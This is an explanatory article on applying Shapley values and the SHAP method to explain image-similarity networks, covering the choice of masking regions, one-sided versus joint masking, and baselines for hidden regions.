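# Explaining image-similarity models with Shapley values

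## Image-similarity networks and the Shapley value

An image-similarity network is a neural network that turns each picture into a vector, typically a list of a few hundred numbers, and scores how alike two pictures are by comparing their vectors. Shopping sites use these scores to find products that resemble the one on screen, and face-recognition systems use them to decide whether two photographs show the same person. The score is a single number that doesn't indicate which parts of the pictures produced it. Two photographs of a handbag might score 0.9 because of the bag, the table under it, or a watermark in the corner.

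SHAP, a family of methods and a software package for explaining the outputs of machine-learning models, is one way to explain an image-similarity score. The software repeatedly hides regions of the pictures, records how the score changes, and gives each region a share of the score. The shares follow a formula that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in the early 1950s for dividing the proceeds of cooperation among the players of a game. Users usually see the result as a heatmap, with red over the regions that raised the score and blue over those that lowered it.

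### From two pictures to one score

The design goes back to *Signature Verification using a "Siamese" Time Delay Neural Network* (Bromley, Guyon and colleagues, 1994). The goal was to verify signatures written on a pen tablet, using a reference small enough to fit into 80 bytes on the magnetic strip of a credit card. The network was called "Siamese" because it had two identical halves joined at the output. Each half turned one signature into a vector, and the output was the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. Training pushed that cosine towards 1 for two genuine signatures and towards −0.9 or −1 when one was a forgery. With the threshold set to catch 80% of forgeries, the best version accepted 95.5% of genuine signatures.

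Bromley and colleagues made both halves share the same weights, the numbers inside a network that training adjusts, so there is in effect one network applied twice. Its two output vectors are directly comparable, and swapping the pictures doesn't change the score. When the system is in use, only one half has to run, because the other vector can come from storage. A search engine uses this to process its whole catalogue in advance.

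The vector for one picture is its embedding. For two embeddings a and b, the cosine similarity is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths:

$$s(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}$$

The cosine similarity of two embeddings is 1 when they point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. For example, the vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3) both have length 5 and their dot product is 24, so their cosine similarity is 24/25, or 0.96. Many systems rescale every embedding to length 1, so the cosine similarity is just the dot product.

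Other networks use distances. *FaceNet* (2015), a face-recognition system with embeddings of 128 numbers, learns to make the squared distance between two embeddings reflect how alike the faces are, from 0 for identical faces to 4 for the most different. For embeddings of length 1, the squared distance equals 2 − 2s, so distance and similarity rank pairs identically, as *ScoreShield* (2026), a paper on releasing similarity scores privately, points out.

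One way to train the network is with the contrastive loss, which Utkin, Kovalev and Kasimov (2019) use in *An explanation method for Siamese neural networks*. It works on pairs of images labelled as similar or dissimilar. For a similar pair, the penalty is the squared distance between the embeddings. For a dissimilar pair, it is a fixed margin minus the squared distance, or zero if the squared distance exceeds the margin. Because the penalty depends only on distances, a network that matches images by background colour does as well as one that matches them by the object's shape if both produce the same distances. This is a major reason to inspect a trained network.

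### Search, verification and copy detection

In visual search, the query image is the picture a search starts from, and the retrieved images are the pictures it returns. Yada, Akiyama and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Visual Recommendation on E-commerce Platforms Using Vision-Language Models*, describe such a system at Mercari, a Japanese marketplace with more than 20 million monthly users. They took SigLIP, a model pretrained on images with text, and trained it further on a million product photographs and their titles. It produces embeddings of 768 numbers, which they compress to 128 and compare with tens of millions of stored embeddings. In a live test against the previous model, the click-through rate on recommended items rose by 50% and the rate of purchases by 14%. Before showing the closest matches to the shopper, the system drops items whose price is far from that of the query item,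 then reorders the rest by category. An explanation of the similarity score therefore covers only one stage of the recommendation.

Face verification compares a pair's similarity score with a threshold to decide whether the two faces match. Raising the threshold admits fewer impostor pairs but rejects more genuine ones. *Position* (2026), a paper on age-estimation models, states that state-of-the-art face recognition rejects under 1% of genuine pairs when it admits 0.01% of impostor pairs.

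Copy detection looks for edited versions of the same picture, such as ones that have been cropped, recoloured, or cut out and pasted into another scene. Lu, Nie and colleagues (2026) distinguish two kinds of model for this in *Tracing Copied Pixels and Regularizing Patch Affinity in Copy Detection*. A descriptor computes an embedding for each picture and compares the embeddings by cosine similarity, whereas a matcher takes in both pictures and classifies the pair directly. On DISC21, a benchmark with a million reference images, their matcher reached an average precision of 88.7% and their descriptor 72.6%. The descriptor, which is the image-similarity network of the two, is less accurate, but its embeddings can be stored and searched.

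Image-similarity networks can give high scores for unexpected reasons. *MONET* (2026), a dataset for training image generators, removed duplicates by grouping pictures whose copy-detection embeddings had a cosine similarity of at least 0.75. Its documentation includes a case where the network gave scores of 0.92 and 0.91 to images whose underlying data and titles were completely different. *Nearly Blank Images, High Semantic Similarity* (2026) tries to produce misleading scores deliberately. Its method edits a few hundred of a picture's 150,528 colour values, well under 1%, to try to make the picture's embedding retrieve a target chosen beforehand. A user could not detect the problem in either case from the score alone.

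### Why a classifier's explanation does not carry over

An attribution is a number that measures how much a region contributed to the score. A region is a group of pixels, such as a grid square, that the method hides or shows as a unit. A heatmap displays these numbers as colours over the picture. A classifier's heatmap is easy to describe because it involves one picture and one named output. For the output "dog", it shows how much each region raised the score.

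A similarity score depends on two pictures and has no class. Plummer, Vasileva and colleagues (2019), in *Why do These Match?*, stress that the interaction between the pictures determines which features matter, so replacing one picture can change the important regions of the other. Their example is a ring matched with a necklace, where the colour of the metal may matter more than any distinct part of the object. A heatmap for a similarity network therefore explains a picture only in relation to the one it is compared with. Roberts, Bevandić and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Image Similarity with Automatically Extracted Concept Activation Vectors*, likewise object that the classical explanation methods target functions of one input and often cannot be applied directly to similarity.

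The lack of a class also removes the usual starting point for an explanation. With a classifier, one can start from the output for "dog" and work backwards. An embedding has hundreds of coordinates, none of which has a name, and the largest few can leave most of the similarity unexplained. In *Visualizing Deep Similarity Networks*, Stylianou, Souvenir and Pless (2019) examined 1,000 pairs of face images, each pair from the same class, and found that the ten coordinates that contributed most accounted, on average, for less than 30% of the similarity score.

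Their answer was to split the whole score over locations in the picture. Many image networks end with an averaging step: the last convolutional layer produces a vector α for each cell of a K × K grid, and the embedding β is the average of those vectors. The dot product of an average is the average of the dot products, so the similarity of pictures i and j breaks up exactly:

$$s=\sum_{x,y}\frac{\alpha^{(i)}_{x,y}\cdot\beta^{(j)}}{K^2\,\lVert\beta^{(i)}\rVert\,\lVert\beta^{(j)}\rVert}$$

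Each term belongs to one grid cell, and the terms add up to the score. On photographs of two different hotel rooms, the resulting heatmaps highlighted similar light fixtures mounted on the headboards.

This takes little compute and the sums are exact, but it requires access to the network's internals and a suitable final layer. A subtler difficulty is that the length of β⁽ⁱ⁾, in the denominator, depends on every cell in the picture. Removing one cell would therefore change all the other terms too, so a cell's term is not the amount by which the score would fall without it. *Axiomatic Explanations for Visual Search, Retrieval, and Similarity Learning* (Hamilton, Lundberg and colleagues, 2021) finds that a closely related map differs from the Shapley value for this kind of reason when the network uses cosine similarity.

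### Dividing the score with the Shapley value

The Shapley value starts from what happens when regions are present or absent, and needs no access to the network's interior. The regions are the players in a game. A value function v(S) gives the similarity score when only the regions in the set S are visible (for a pair of pictures there is more than one way to set this up). If N is the set of all n regions, the Shapley value of region i is

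$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

The term in square brackets is the change in the score when region i is revealed alongside the regions already in S. The fraction is the share of all orders of revealing the regions in which exactly those in S come before i. The formula therefore gives the average change in the score when region i is revealed, taken over every order in which the regions can be revealed one at a time.

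Take a picture with two regions, A and B. With both hidden the score is 0.2, which is the baseline score v(∅). With only A visible it is 0.7, with only B visible 0.3, and with both 0.9. There are two orders:

| Order | Change when A appears | Change when B appears |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5 | 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2 |
| B, then A | 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 | 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1 |
| Average | 0.55 | 0.15 |

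Region A gets 0.55 and region B gets 0.15. These values sum to 0.7, the full score of 0.9 minus the baseline score of 0.2.

The values from simpler methods do not add up in this way. Hiding each region in turn from the complete picture gives A 0.6 and B 0.2, a total of 0.8, which is 0.1 too high. Showing each region on its own gives 0.5 and 0.1, a total of 0.6, which is 0.1 too low because the two regions together raise the score by 0.1 more than the sum of their separate effects. The Shapley value splits this joint effect equally, adding 0.05 to each region's separate effect.

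Hamilton and colleagues list four properties that explain the equal split, and only the Shapley value has all four. Symmetry requires that relabelling the regions make no difference, so two regions that add the same amount in every situation get the same attribution. The dummy property gives zero to a region that never changes the score. Efficiency requires the attributions to sum to v(N) − v(∅), as 0.55 and 0.15 did above. Linearity requires that if the value function is the sum of two others, its attributions are the sums of theirs, and that doubling the value function doubles the attributions.

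Linearity is the least obvious of these, since it relates explanations of different games and reveals little about any one picture, but it is useful for similarity networks. The squared distance between embeddings of length 1 is 2 − 2s, where s is their cosine similarity. The constant 2 cancels in every difference, so a region's attribution for the squared distance is exactly −2 times its attribution for the cosine similarity. The heatmap has the same pattern with the signs reversed. This relation does not carry over to the match or non-match decision of a face-verification system, because a threshold is not a linear function of the score.

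The Shapley axioms give a unique answer only for a given value function, which depends on what replaces a hidden region. People who choose different replacements define different games, and the axioms don't determine which game is right. Computing the values exactly also requires 2ⁿ scores for n regions, which means four scores for two regions but about 563 trillion for a 7 × 7 grid. In practice, software estimates the values from a limited number of model runs.

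### From game theory to image similarity

Shapley introduced his value in *A value for n-person games* (1953) to measure what the prospect of playing a game is worth to each player. Without such a measure, game theory could not handle games that depend on other games. He showed that three axioms suffice to determine the value. He also assumed that players can transfer their winnings among themselves, that they cooperate, and that the value function represents the game adequately. The last assumption is especially important when the players are patches of a photograph.

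Researchers applied Shapley values to statistical models well before SHAP. Shapley regression values, one early version, require retraining the model on every subset of its input features. A later version, Shapley sampling values, avoids retraining by replacing a missing feature with values drawn from the training data. This made it feasible to explain large networks, which are impractical to retrain thousands of times.

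Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee then brought these strands together, first in *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) and then in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), which introduced SHAP. In the 2017 paper, they showed that six existing methods all approximate a model by adding a constant and one fixed amount for each feature present. In the example above, the constant is 0.2 and the amounts are 0.55 for region A and 0.15 for the other region. The sum is exact when both regions are visible or both are hidden. With only A visible, it gives 0.75, while the true score is 0.7.

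Lundberg and Lee proved that, among explanations of this form, only the Shapley values satisfy three conditions: the sum matches the model's output for the actual input, absent features get zero attribution, and a feature's attribution never falls when a change to the model leaves its contribution the same or larger in every situation. The last condition, consistency, takes the place of linearity and is easier to defend, because an explanation that lowered a region's attribution after the model had come to depend on it more would be hard to take seriously.

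Methods for explaining similarity networks came later. Stylianou and colleagues published one in January 2019, though that November Utkin and colleagues still knew of no appropriate algorithm for explaining a Siamese network. In a paper that appeared in 2019 and was revised in 2020, Plummer and colleagues carried out what they describe as the first quantitative study of the question. They adapted several methods that hide parts of an image, including LIME, which deletes random sets of regions and fits a linear model to the resulting scores. None of their methods computed Shapley values. Earlier work that Hamilton and colleagues cite had applied LIME and a version of SHAP only to text search.

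Hamilton and colleagues, including Lundberg, applied Shapley values to image similarity in 2021. They kept one image whole, hid regions of the other, and treated the similarity as the value of the game, which let them use existing methods for explaining classifiers on visual search. They also extended the theory to pairs of regions, one from each image. *Visually Wired NFTs* (2023), a study of how digital artworks draw on one another, later applied SHAP to a pair of vision models with shared weights. It blurred groups of pixels in both images, not just one, and explained the predicted probability that the two were similar.

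## Treating a similarity score as a game between image regions

Hamilton and colleagues hid regions of one picture, whereas *Visually Wired NFTs* hid regions of both, so they computed Shapley values for different games. The game also depends on how one divides a picture into regions and which number is the score. Each of these choices can change the heatmap even when the network stays the same.

### What counts as a region

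If each region were a single pixel, the smallest possible size, a 224 × 224 image would have 50,176 players, and hiding one would barely affect the score. *Owen-based Semantics and Hierarchy-Aware Explanation (O-Shap)* (Zhou, Xiao and Weng, 2026) argues that neighbouring pixels are also redundant. A network's filters may respond in the same way whether or not one pixel of an object is visible, so each pixel gets an attribution near zero even though the object matters. Hiding a pixel can't be without effect for every pixel in every situation, because revealing the object one pixel at a time has to change the score at some step. Thousands of pixels therefore share the object's attribution, and each share is too small to be informative.

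Most methods therefore group pixels. The SHAP package cuts the picture into rectangles by default. Other methods use superpixels, which are groups of adjacent pixels with similar colours, usually found with the SLIC algorithm. Hamilton and colleagues used about 50 superpixels for a 224 × 224 picture, or roughly 1,000 pixels each. Vision transformers already process a picture as a sequence of square patches, which can serve as the regions. *Explaining Similarity in Vision-Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions* (Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues, 2025) uses 49 patches for one version of CLIP, a model that embeds pictures and text in the same space, and 196 for another. *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (2026) adds object proposals and semantic masks to these options, so a region can also be a whole object that another model has outlined.

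The choice of regions matters because the regions are the players, and a different set of players gives a different explanation. Prabhakaran, Rocchi and Franchi (2026) make this argument in *MorphoSHAP* and provide some evidence for it. They explained image classifiers with KernelSHAP, a sampling method for estimating Shapley values, using several kinds of region. They then restored the pixels of each picture from most to least important and tracked the probability of the predicted class. On ImageNet, a standard set of photographs, the average probability was 0.74 with SLIC superpixels, 0.55 with regions made by splitting the picture into bright and dark areas, and 0.88 with their own regions. Their regions are connected bright or dark shapes that can nest inside one another.

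Zhou and colleagues object that both rectangles and superpixels can split one object or merge unrelated ones. Neither is clearly better for similarity networks. Plummer and colleagues found that LIME, which deletes superpixels, was the best of the methods they tested at finding the pixels whose removal lowered the similarity of animal photographs. They suggest that superpixels can capture whole parts of an animal. On fashion photographs, LIME did worst of the methods that left the other picture in the pair unaltered. They suggest that the important detail there may lie along an edge, such as the cut of a dress, which superpixels represent poorly.

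Hamilton and colleagues compared superpixels with Partition SHAP, which uses squares that it can divide into smaller squares. They blurred the 30% of pixels with the highest attributions and measured how far the cosine similarity fell. On photographs from the Pascal VOC dataset, the fall was at least as large with squares as with superpixels for all four networks they tested (for DenseNet121, 0.26 with squares and 0.24 with superpixels). Both methods had 5,000 model evaluations, but the squares could be finer than the superpixels, so the results may reflect size as well as shape. Partition SHAP also estimates the Owen value, a variant of the Shapley value that averages only over orders in which the members of a group appear together.

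A region can also be a position in a feature map, the grid of vectors that a convolutional network computes before its final averaging step. Hiding a position means replacing its vector, so the slow early layers need to run only once. However, each vector depends on a wide area of the picture, so when one is replaced, neighbouring vectors still contain information about the corresponding square of the photograph. In the same blurring test, KernelSHAP produced a larger fall with superpixels than with feature-map positions on all four networks, for example 0.24 against 0.20 for DenseNet121. The test somewhat favours superpixels because it also hides pixels.

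### Hiding regions in one picture or in both

Let x be the query image and y the retrieved image. Hamilton and colleagues define a game for one-sided masking and another for joint masking:

$$v_1(S)=d(x,\mathrm{mask}(y,S))$$

$$v_2(S)=d(\mathrm{mask}(x,S),\mathrm{mask}(y,S))$$

In v₁ the players are the regions of y, and x stays whole. Swapping x and y gives a game that explains x instead. In v₂ the players are the regions of both pictures, and each picture's mask uses only the regions in S that belong to that picture.

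Hamilton and colleagues describe the mask as replacing the regions in S, which would make S the set of hidden regions. But when they check that the attributions add up, v(N) is the score of the two whole pictures and v(∅) is the score with the regions blurred, which requires S to be the set of visible regions. Switching between these definitions changes the sign of every Shapley value, because adding a region to S hides it under the first and reveals it under the second. With S as the visible set, mask(y,S) is the picture y with everything outside S hidden.

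The meaning of d is also inconsistent. Hamilton and colleagues introduce it as a "distance-like" function, where smaller values mean a better match, but their main formula and experiments use similarities, where larger values do. If d is a distance, a region that helps the match gets a negative value when S is the visible set, but a positive value when S is the hidden set, because the two reversals cancel. Anyone comparing colours between two implementations has to check both conventions first. In what follows, d is a similarity and S is the visible set.

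The case for joint masking starts from a weakness of hiding areas in only one picture. In *Visualizing and Understanding Contrastive Learning*, Sammani, Joukovsky and Deligiannis (2022) slid a blank square over one picture and recorded the drop in similarity. They point out that the score may not drop even when the hidden area matters, because the surroundings are still visible in both pictures and may be enough for a match. This is a serious problem for methods that hide one area at a time, but less so for Shapley values, which also cover cases where the surroundings are hidden. Suppose a dog's face and its collar are each enough to raise the score from 0 to 1. Hiding either one alone changes nothing, so both appear irrelevant. The Shapley value gives each of them 0.5, because each raises the score only when it is added before the other, which happens in half of the possible orders.

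Sammani and colleagues' remedy was to hide areas in both pictures at once, which made it harder to tell which mask caused a drop in the similarity score. If one mask covers a dog's face and the other covers plain background, the face is probably responsible. They therefore credited the masked area in whichever picture had the shorter feature vector after masking, assuming that its mask had removed something the network responded to strongly. Computing Shapley values doesn't require such a rule, because each comparison is between sets that differ by a single region, and a background region that never changes the score gets a value of zero.

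Plummer and colleagues raise a stronger objection to joint masking. They imagine two items of clothing that count as similar if both have a special button or if neither does. Hiding the button in one picture lowers the similarity, but hiding it in both raises the similarity again. Suppose the score is 1 when both pictures show the button or neither does, and −1 otherwise. With one-sided masking, revealing the button in y raises the score from −1 to 1, so the button's value is 2. With joint masking, revealing the first button lowers the score from 1 to −1, and revealing the second raises it back to 1. Each button's value is the average of −2 and +2, which is 0, so the heatmaps would be blank over the button even though it decides the match.

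Plummer and colleagues generally got better results when they masked only one picture and kept the other whole. On the fashion photographs, one-sided masking did better in all six comparisons between otherwise identical methods. On the animal photographs, joint masking did better in four of six, though most of the differences were under one point on a 100-point scale. Their test changed pixels in only one of the pictures, as one-sided masking does. None of these methods computed Shapley values, so the results are only indirect evidence about v₁ and v₂.

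Plummer and colleagues also worried about the amount of computation, since combining N versions of one picture with M versions of the other would take N × M runs of the model. A network that embeds each picture separately needs only N + M embeddings, and comparing them takes little computation. Baniecki and colleagues use this saving in a joint game for pictures and captions, where the players are image patches and pieces of text. Joint masking still doubles the number of players when the two pictures have equally many regions, so two grids of 49 squares have 98 players.

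One-sided masking suits visual search better, because the query is fixed and the user wants to know what in the retrieved picture made it match. Joint masking is suited to explaining how the whole score builds up from two hidden pictures, and it is the starting point for measuring which part of one picture matches which part of the other. The attributions in v₁ sum to the full score minus the score of x against a fully hidden y, while those in v₂ sum, over both pictures, to the full score minus the score of two fully hidden pictures.

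### Which output the values explain

Cosine similarity is the obvious output to explain. For embeddings of length 1, using the squared distance instead reverses the signs in the map but keeps its pattern. Using the ordinary distance also changes the pattern, because it involves a square root. In the earlier example, regions A and B had values of 0.55 and 0.15, so B accounted for 21% of the total. If the output is the distance √(2 − 2s), the values become −0.61 and −0.20, and B's share rises to 25%. This happens even though both outputs rank every pair of pictures in the same order from most to least similar.

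Software written for classifiers may expect a list of class probabilities. *Visually Wired NFTs* deals with this by turning the cosine similarity, sim, into a pair of outputs, (sim, 1 − sim), which stand for "similar" and "not similar". By linearity, each region's value for the second output is exactly minus its value for the first:

$$\phi_i(1-\mathrm{sim})=-\phi_i(\mathrm{sim})$$

The software can therefore draw two heatmaps, but the second is the first with red and blue swapped, so it offers no independent evidence about why the pictures differ. The outputs needn't be true probabilities. A cosine similarity of −0.2 would give the pair (−0.2, 1.2), and the Shapley values would still be well defined because the formula only subtracts and averages scores.

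### The dot product as the simplest case

The effect of joint masking is easiest to see when the score is a plain dot product. Suppose each region contributes a fixed vector to its picture's embedding, so that the embedding of x is X = Σxᵢ and the embedding of y is Y = Σyⱼ. A hidden region contributes the zero vector. With one-sided masking the game is

$$v_1(S)=\Bigl\langle X,\sum_{j\in S}y_j\Bigr\rangle=\sum_{j\in S}\langle X,y_j\rangle$$

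where the angle brackets denote the dot product. Revealing region j always adds ⟨X, yⱼ⟩, whatever else is visible. The average over all orders is therefore the same number, and region j has the Shapley value ⟨X, yⱼ⟩.

With joint masking, the score is a sum over pairs of visible regions, one from each picture:

$$v_2(S)=\sum_{i\in S}\sum_{j\in S}\langle x_i,y_j\rangle$$

By linearity, one can treat each term as a small game of its own. The term ⟨xᵢ, yⱼ⟩ enters the score only when both regions are visible, so whichever of the two appears second gets all of it. Region j appears second in half of the orders and thus receives half of the term. Adding up over all the regions of x gives

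$$\phi_j(v_2)=\tfrac12\sum_i\langle x_i,y_j\rangle=\tfrac12\langle X,y_j\rangle$$

This is half of the one-sided value, and the other half goes to the regions of x. Hamilton and colleagues describe the general principle, which is due to the economist John Harsanyi. If part of the score arises only when a given group is complete, the Shapley value divides that part equally among the group's members. In a dot product, every such group is a pair with one region from each picture.

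For example, let x have region vectors (2, 0) and (0, 1), and let y have (1, 0) and (1, 2). The embeddings are (2, 1) and (2, 2), and their dot product is 6.

| Region | One-sided value | Joint value |
|---|---|---|
| y₁ = (1, 0) | 2 | 1 |
| y₂ = (1, 2) | 4 | 2 |
| x₁ = (2, 0) | 4 | 2 |
| x₂ = (0, 1) | 2 | 1 |

The one-sided values come from two separate games and sum to 6 in each. The joint values come from one game and sum to 6 across both pictures. If the software scales its colours to the largest value, the two methods produce identical heatmaps.

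This equivalence depends on the zero baseline. Suppose hidden regions contribute something other than zero. Let A be the embedding of x when all its regions are hidden, and let bⱼ be the vector that region j of y contributes when hidden. The same algebra gives ⟨X, yⱼ − bⱼ⟩ for one-sided masking and ⟨(X + A)/2, yⱼ − bⱼ⟩ for joint masking. Joint masking therefore compares region j with the average of the embeddings of x fully visible and fully hidden. When A is zero, the joint value is half the one-sided value. In the button example, the embedding is 1 with the button and −1 without it, so X and A cancel and the joint value is 0.

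### Search Activation Maps and the problem with cosine similarity

Convolutional networks that end with an averaging step, called global average pooling or GAP, come close to this simple case, since each position contributes its own vector divided by the number of positions. Proposition 4.1 in Hamilton and colleagues' paper gives the Shapley values for one-sided masking when the score is the dot product of two such averages. For a map of height H and width W, the value of the position (h, w) in y is

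$$\phi_{(h,w)}=\frac{1}{HW}\sum_c \mathrm{GAP}(x)_c\,\bigl(y_{chw}-b_{chw}\bigr)$$

Here c runs over the coordinates of the vectors, y is the feature map of the retrieved picture, and b is the background that replaces a hidden position. A position's value is large when its vector points the same way as the query's average vector, and more so than the background does.

The proof uses three of the Shapley axioms. Linearity splits the score into one small game per position. In each game, every position but one is a dummy and gets a value of zero. Efficiency then gives the remaining position the full difference between its visible and hidden contributions. Computing the values therefore requires no sampling, and the network processes each picture only once.

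Hamilton and colleagues call the resulting heatmap a Search Activation Map, or SAM, after the Class Activation Map, which serves a similar purpose for classifiers. SAM adds the background term to a method that Zhu and colleagues published in 2019.

The formula no longer gives the Shapley values when the score is the cosine similarity. With one-sided masking and a zero background, the game becomes

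$$v_1(S)=\frac{\langle X,Y_S\rangle}{\lVert X\rVert\,\lVert Y_S\rVert}$$

where Y_S is the embedding of y with only the positions in S visible. The length of Y_S changes with every position that appears, so linearity can no longer separate the positions. With every position hidden, the cosine is not even defined, because the length of Y_S is zero.

Suppose one picture has the embedding X = (1, 0), and the other picture, y, has two positions that contribute (1, 0) and (0, 1) to its embedding. The cosine similarity of the whole pictures is 0.71. Holding the embedding lengths at their full-picture values, as Stylianou and colleagues do, gives 0.71 to the first position and 0 to the second, whose contribution is orthogonal to X. The Shapley values are 0.85 and −0.15 if the score with no positions revealed, which is undefined, is set to 0. The second position gets a negative value because revealing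 it after the first turns the embedding away from X and lowers the score from 1 to 0.71. The map with fixed lengths therefore doesn't show that the second position makes the match worse.

The errors are large in practice. Hamilton and colleagues applied SAM to four networks that use cosine similarity and compared the sum of the attributions with v(N) − v(∅), which it should equal. On Pascal VOC the average discrepancy ranged from 0.47 to 0.56, on a score that cannot exceed 1. They then kept the feature-map positions as regions but estimated the Shapley values by sampling, a method they call Kernel SAM, and the discrepancy fell to 0.00. Kernel SAM also did better in the blurring test, where blurring its highest-ranked pixels lowered the similarity by 0.20 for DenseNet121, compared with 0.12 for SAM.

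The formula also fails for other designs, even when the score is a dot product. Some networks use max pooling, which keeps only the largest value of each coordinate across all positions. If two positions have values of 5 and 4, Stylianou and colleagues' method gives all 5 to the first. But hiding the first only lowers the maximum to 4, so with a zero baseline the Shapley values are 3 and 2. Sammani and colleagues point out that recent contrastive models, which learn from pairs of pictures, add more layers between the pooled features and the vectors they compare. Vision transformers mix information between patches throughout the network, so a patch has no fixed vector that it adds to the embedding. Computing Shapley values for any of these networks requires running the model on many partly hidden pictures.

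## What replaces a hidden region

Most image networks need a value for every pixel, so software has to fill a hidden region with something, such as a blurred copy or a flat grey patch. This replacement is the baseline, and a region's Shapley value is always relative to it. Suppose the baseline is grey and the region is a grey wall. Revealing the wall changes nothing, so its Shapley value is zero, even if the network would give a much lower score to the same picture with a red wall.

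### What each baseline removes and leaves

Blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of the pixels around it. Texture, edges and lettering disappear, but coarse colour and layout remain, so a blurred beach is still a pale band under a blue one. *IBO* (2024), a paper on microscope images of tissue, points out that blur obscures information without eliminating it. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) blurred entire ImageNet photographs and could still roughly tell by eye what they showed. If a network matches dresses mainly by colour, two blurred red dresses will still get a high score, and the heatmap will show little of what the colour contributed.

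A flat colour removes everything inside the region but adds a shape with sharp edges. If the regions are superpixels that follow the outlines of objects, hiding a handbag can leave a grey silhouette of a handbag. The choice of colour also has no firm basis. Jain and colleagues trace the popularity of black to a rule of thumb that inputs near zero are neutral for a simple model, and they consider the choice arbitrary when black covers only part of a picture. Baniecki and colleagues set hidden patches to zero after normalisation, which typically subtracts an average colour from every pixel, so zero corresponds to that average colour rather than black.

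Computing each hidden pixel from its visible neighbours and adding some noise makes the hidden region's silhouette less visible. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) tests this on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. A model trained to pick out the replaced pixels did much worse with this method than when every replaced pixel had the same fixed value.

Replacing a hidden region with patches from other pictures removes its content completely. Hamilton and colleagues allow for this in their general definition of v(S), the expected output when the hidden regions take values from a "background" distribution, such as the other pictures in a catalogue. The resulting image has visible seams, and a borrowed patch may by chance resemble something in the query image. Averaging over many patches reduces the effect of these chance resemblances, but with 20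 replacements for each of 5,000 sets of regions, the network has to embed 100,000 pictures.

Inpainting uses a second model to fill the hidden region with content that plausibly fits the visible part of the picture. It produces the most realistic pictures but removes only what the second model can't reconstruct. If half a handbag is visible, the model will probably paint the other half, and the similarity score will hardly change. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, add that such methods are often complex and can introduce their own artefacts.

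### How unnatural pictures distort the score

Networks learn from ordinary photographs, so a photograph with many squares blacked out is unlike what they were trained on. To study the effect on image classifiers, Jain and colleagues divided ImageNet photographs into squares of 16 × 16 pixels and blacked out more and more of them. With a quarter of the picture black, the predictions of ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, were already largely irrelevant to the photograph. With half of the squares black, they shifted towards a few unrelated classes such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. The network appeared to respond to the pattern of black squares and not to what was still visible. Filling the squares with average or random colours gave similar results. Blurring them reduced the problem, which Jain and colleagues call missingness bias, but did not remove it.

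Image-similarity networks often use the same designs without the final classification layer, so their embeddings probably shift too. With one-sided masking, black squares would make the retrieved image less similar to the intact query image wherever they fall, so even plain background could get a positive value. With joint masking, black squares in both images may push the two embeddings in the same direction and raise the similarity score for a reason unrelated to what the images show.

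The colour of the baseline can also determine which regions rank highest. Jain and colleagues ran LIME on the same photographs with eight baseline colours and compared the highest-ranked regions for each pair of colours. For ResNet-50, the rankings agreed hardly more than random rankings would. Shapley values are computed from the same kind of masked pictures, so the baseline colour probably affects them too.

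Retraining the network on pictures with half of the squares missing reduced the bias considerably. However, retraining produces a different network, and its heatmaps may look more sensible without describing the network that a shopping site or border gate is running.

Roberts and colleagues measured the effect on embeddings directly. They arranged four CIFAR-10 pictures in a 2 × 2 grid, a design they call Multi-CIFAR-10, and replaced one quadrant with each of several baselines. They then embedded the collages with six networks. Their out-of-distribution score is based on the distance from the embedding of an altered collage to the nearest embedding of an unaltered one, so a lower score means that the altered collage looks more normal to the network. These are the averages over 20 runs with 2,000 collages each:

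| Baseline | ConvNeXt | DINOv2 | DINOv3 | ResNet50 | SigLIP | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 1.12 | 1.39 | 1.50 | 1.32 | 1.43 | 1.48 |
| Grey | 1.08 | 1.39 | 1.48 | 1.27 | 1.43 | 1.22 |
| White | 1.10 | 1.35 | 1.43 | 1.31 | 1.43 | 1.45 |
| Average colour of the quadrant | 1.09 | 1.35 | 1.45 | 1.26 | 1.39 | 1.29 |
| Heavy blur | 1.26 | 1.06 | 1.28 | 1.27 | 1.56 | 1.52 |
| Random pixels | 1.10 | 1.71 | 1.89 | 2.08 | 2.55 | 1.22 |

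No baseline is best for every network. Heavy blur does clearly better than black on DINOv2 (1.06 against 1.39) but worse on SigLIP (1.56 against 1.43). Random pixels are by far the worst choice for SigLIP and tie with grey as the best for ViT. Roberts and colleagues repeated the test after adjusting the embeddings so that similarity tracked the share of objects two collages had in common. Blur still did better than black on the same three networks and worse on the other three, although the gap for SigLIP shrank to 0.01.

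Leaving the quadrant untouched would give the lowest score of all in this test, so a low score doesn't make a baseline good. Blur's advantage on the DINO models may come partly from the colour it leaves behind. The test also changes only a quarter of one picture, whereas a Shapley game often hides most of a picture, and sometimes most of both. Baniecki and colleagues give heavily masked inputs less weight because they regard them as the most unnatural. Roberts and colleagues got lower scores than any baseline in the table by removing learned concepts from the embedding, but that method doesn't hide a region of the picture.

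### Deleting patches from a vision transformer

A vision transformer does not need replacement pixels. It turns each image patch into a token, a vector that also encodes the patch's position. The later layers can process any number of tokens, so software can delete the tokens for hidden patches and pass on the rest with their positions intact. Attention masking instead keeps all the tokens but stops the network from using those for hidden patches.

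Jain and colleagues found that deleting tokens avoided most of the bias. With half of the patches gone, a small vision transformer still spread its predictions evenly over the classes, and when a prediction changed, the new class tended to be related to the old one. Blacking out the patches did less damage to the transformer than to ResNet-50, but deleting them worked better. The transformer's LIME rankings never depended on the baseline colour because deletion doesn't use one, but this doesn't show that the rankings were correct. When a hidden region didn't line up with the patches, Jain and colleagues deleted every patch it touched, so hiding a superpixel also removed parts of its neighbours.

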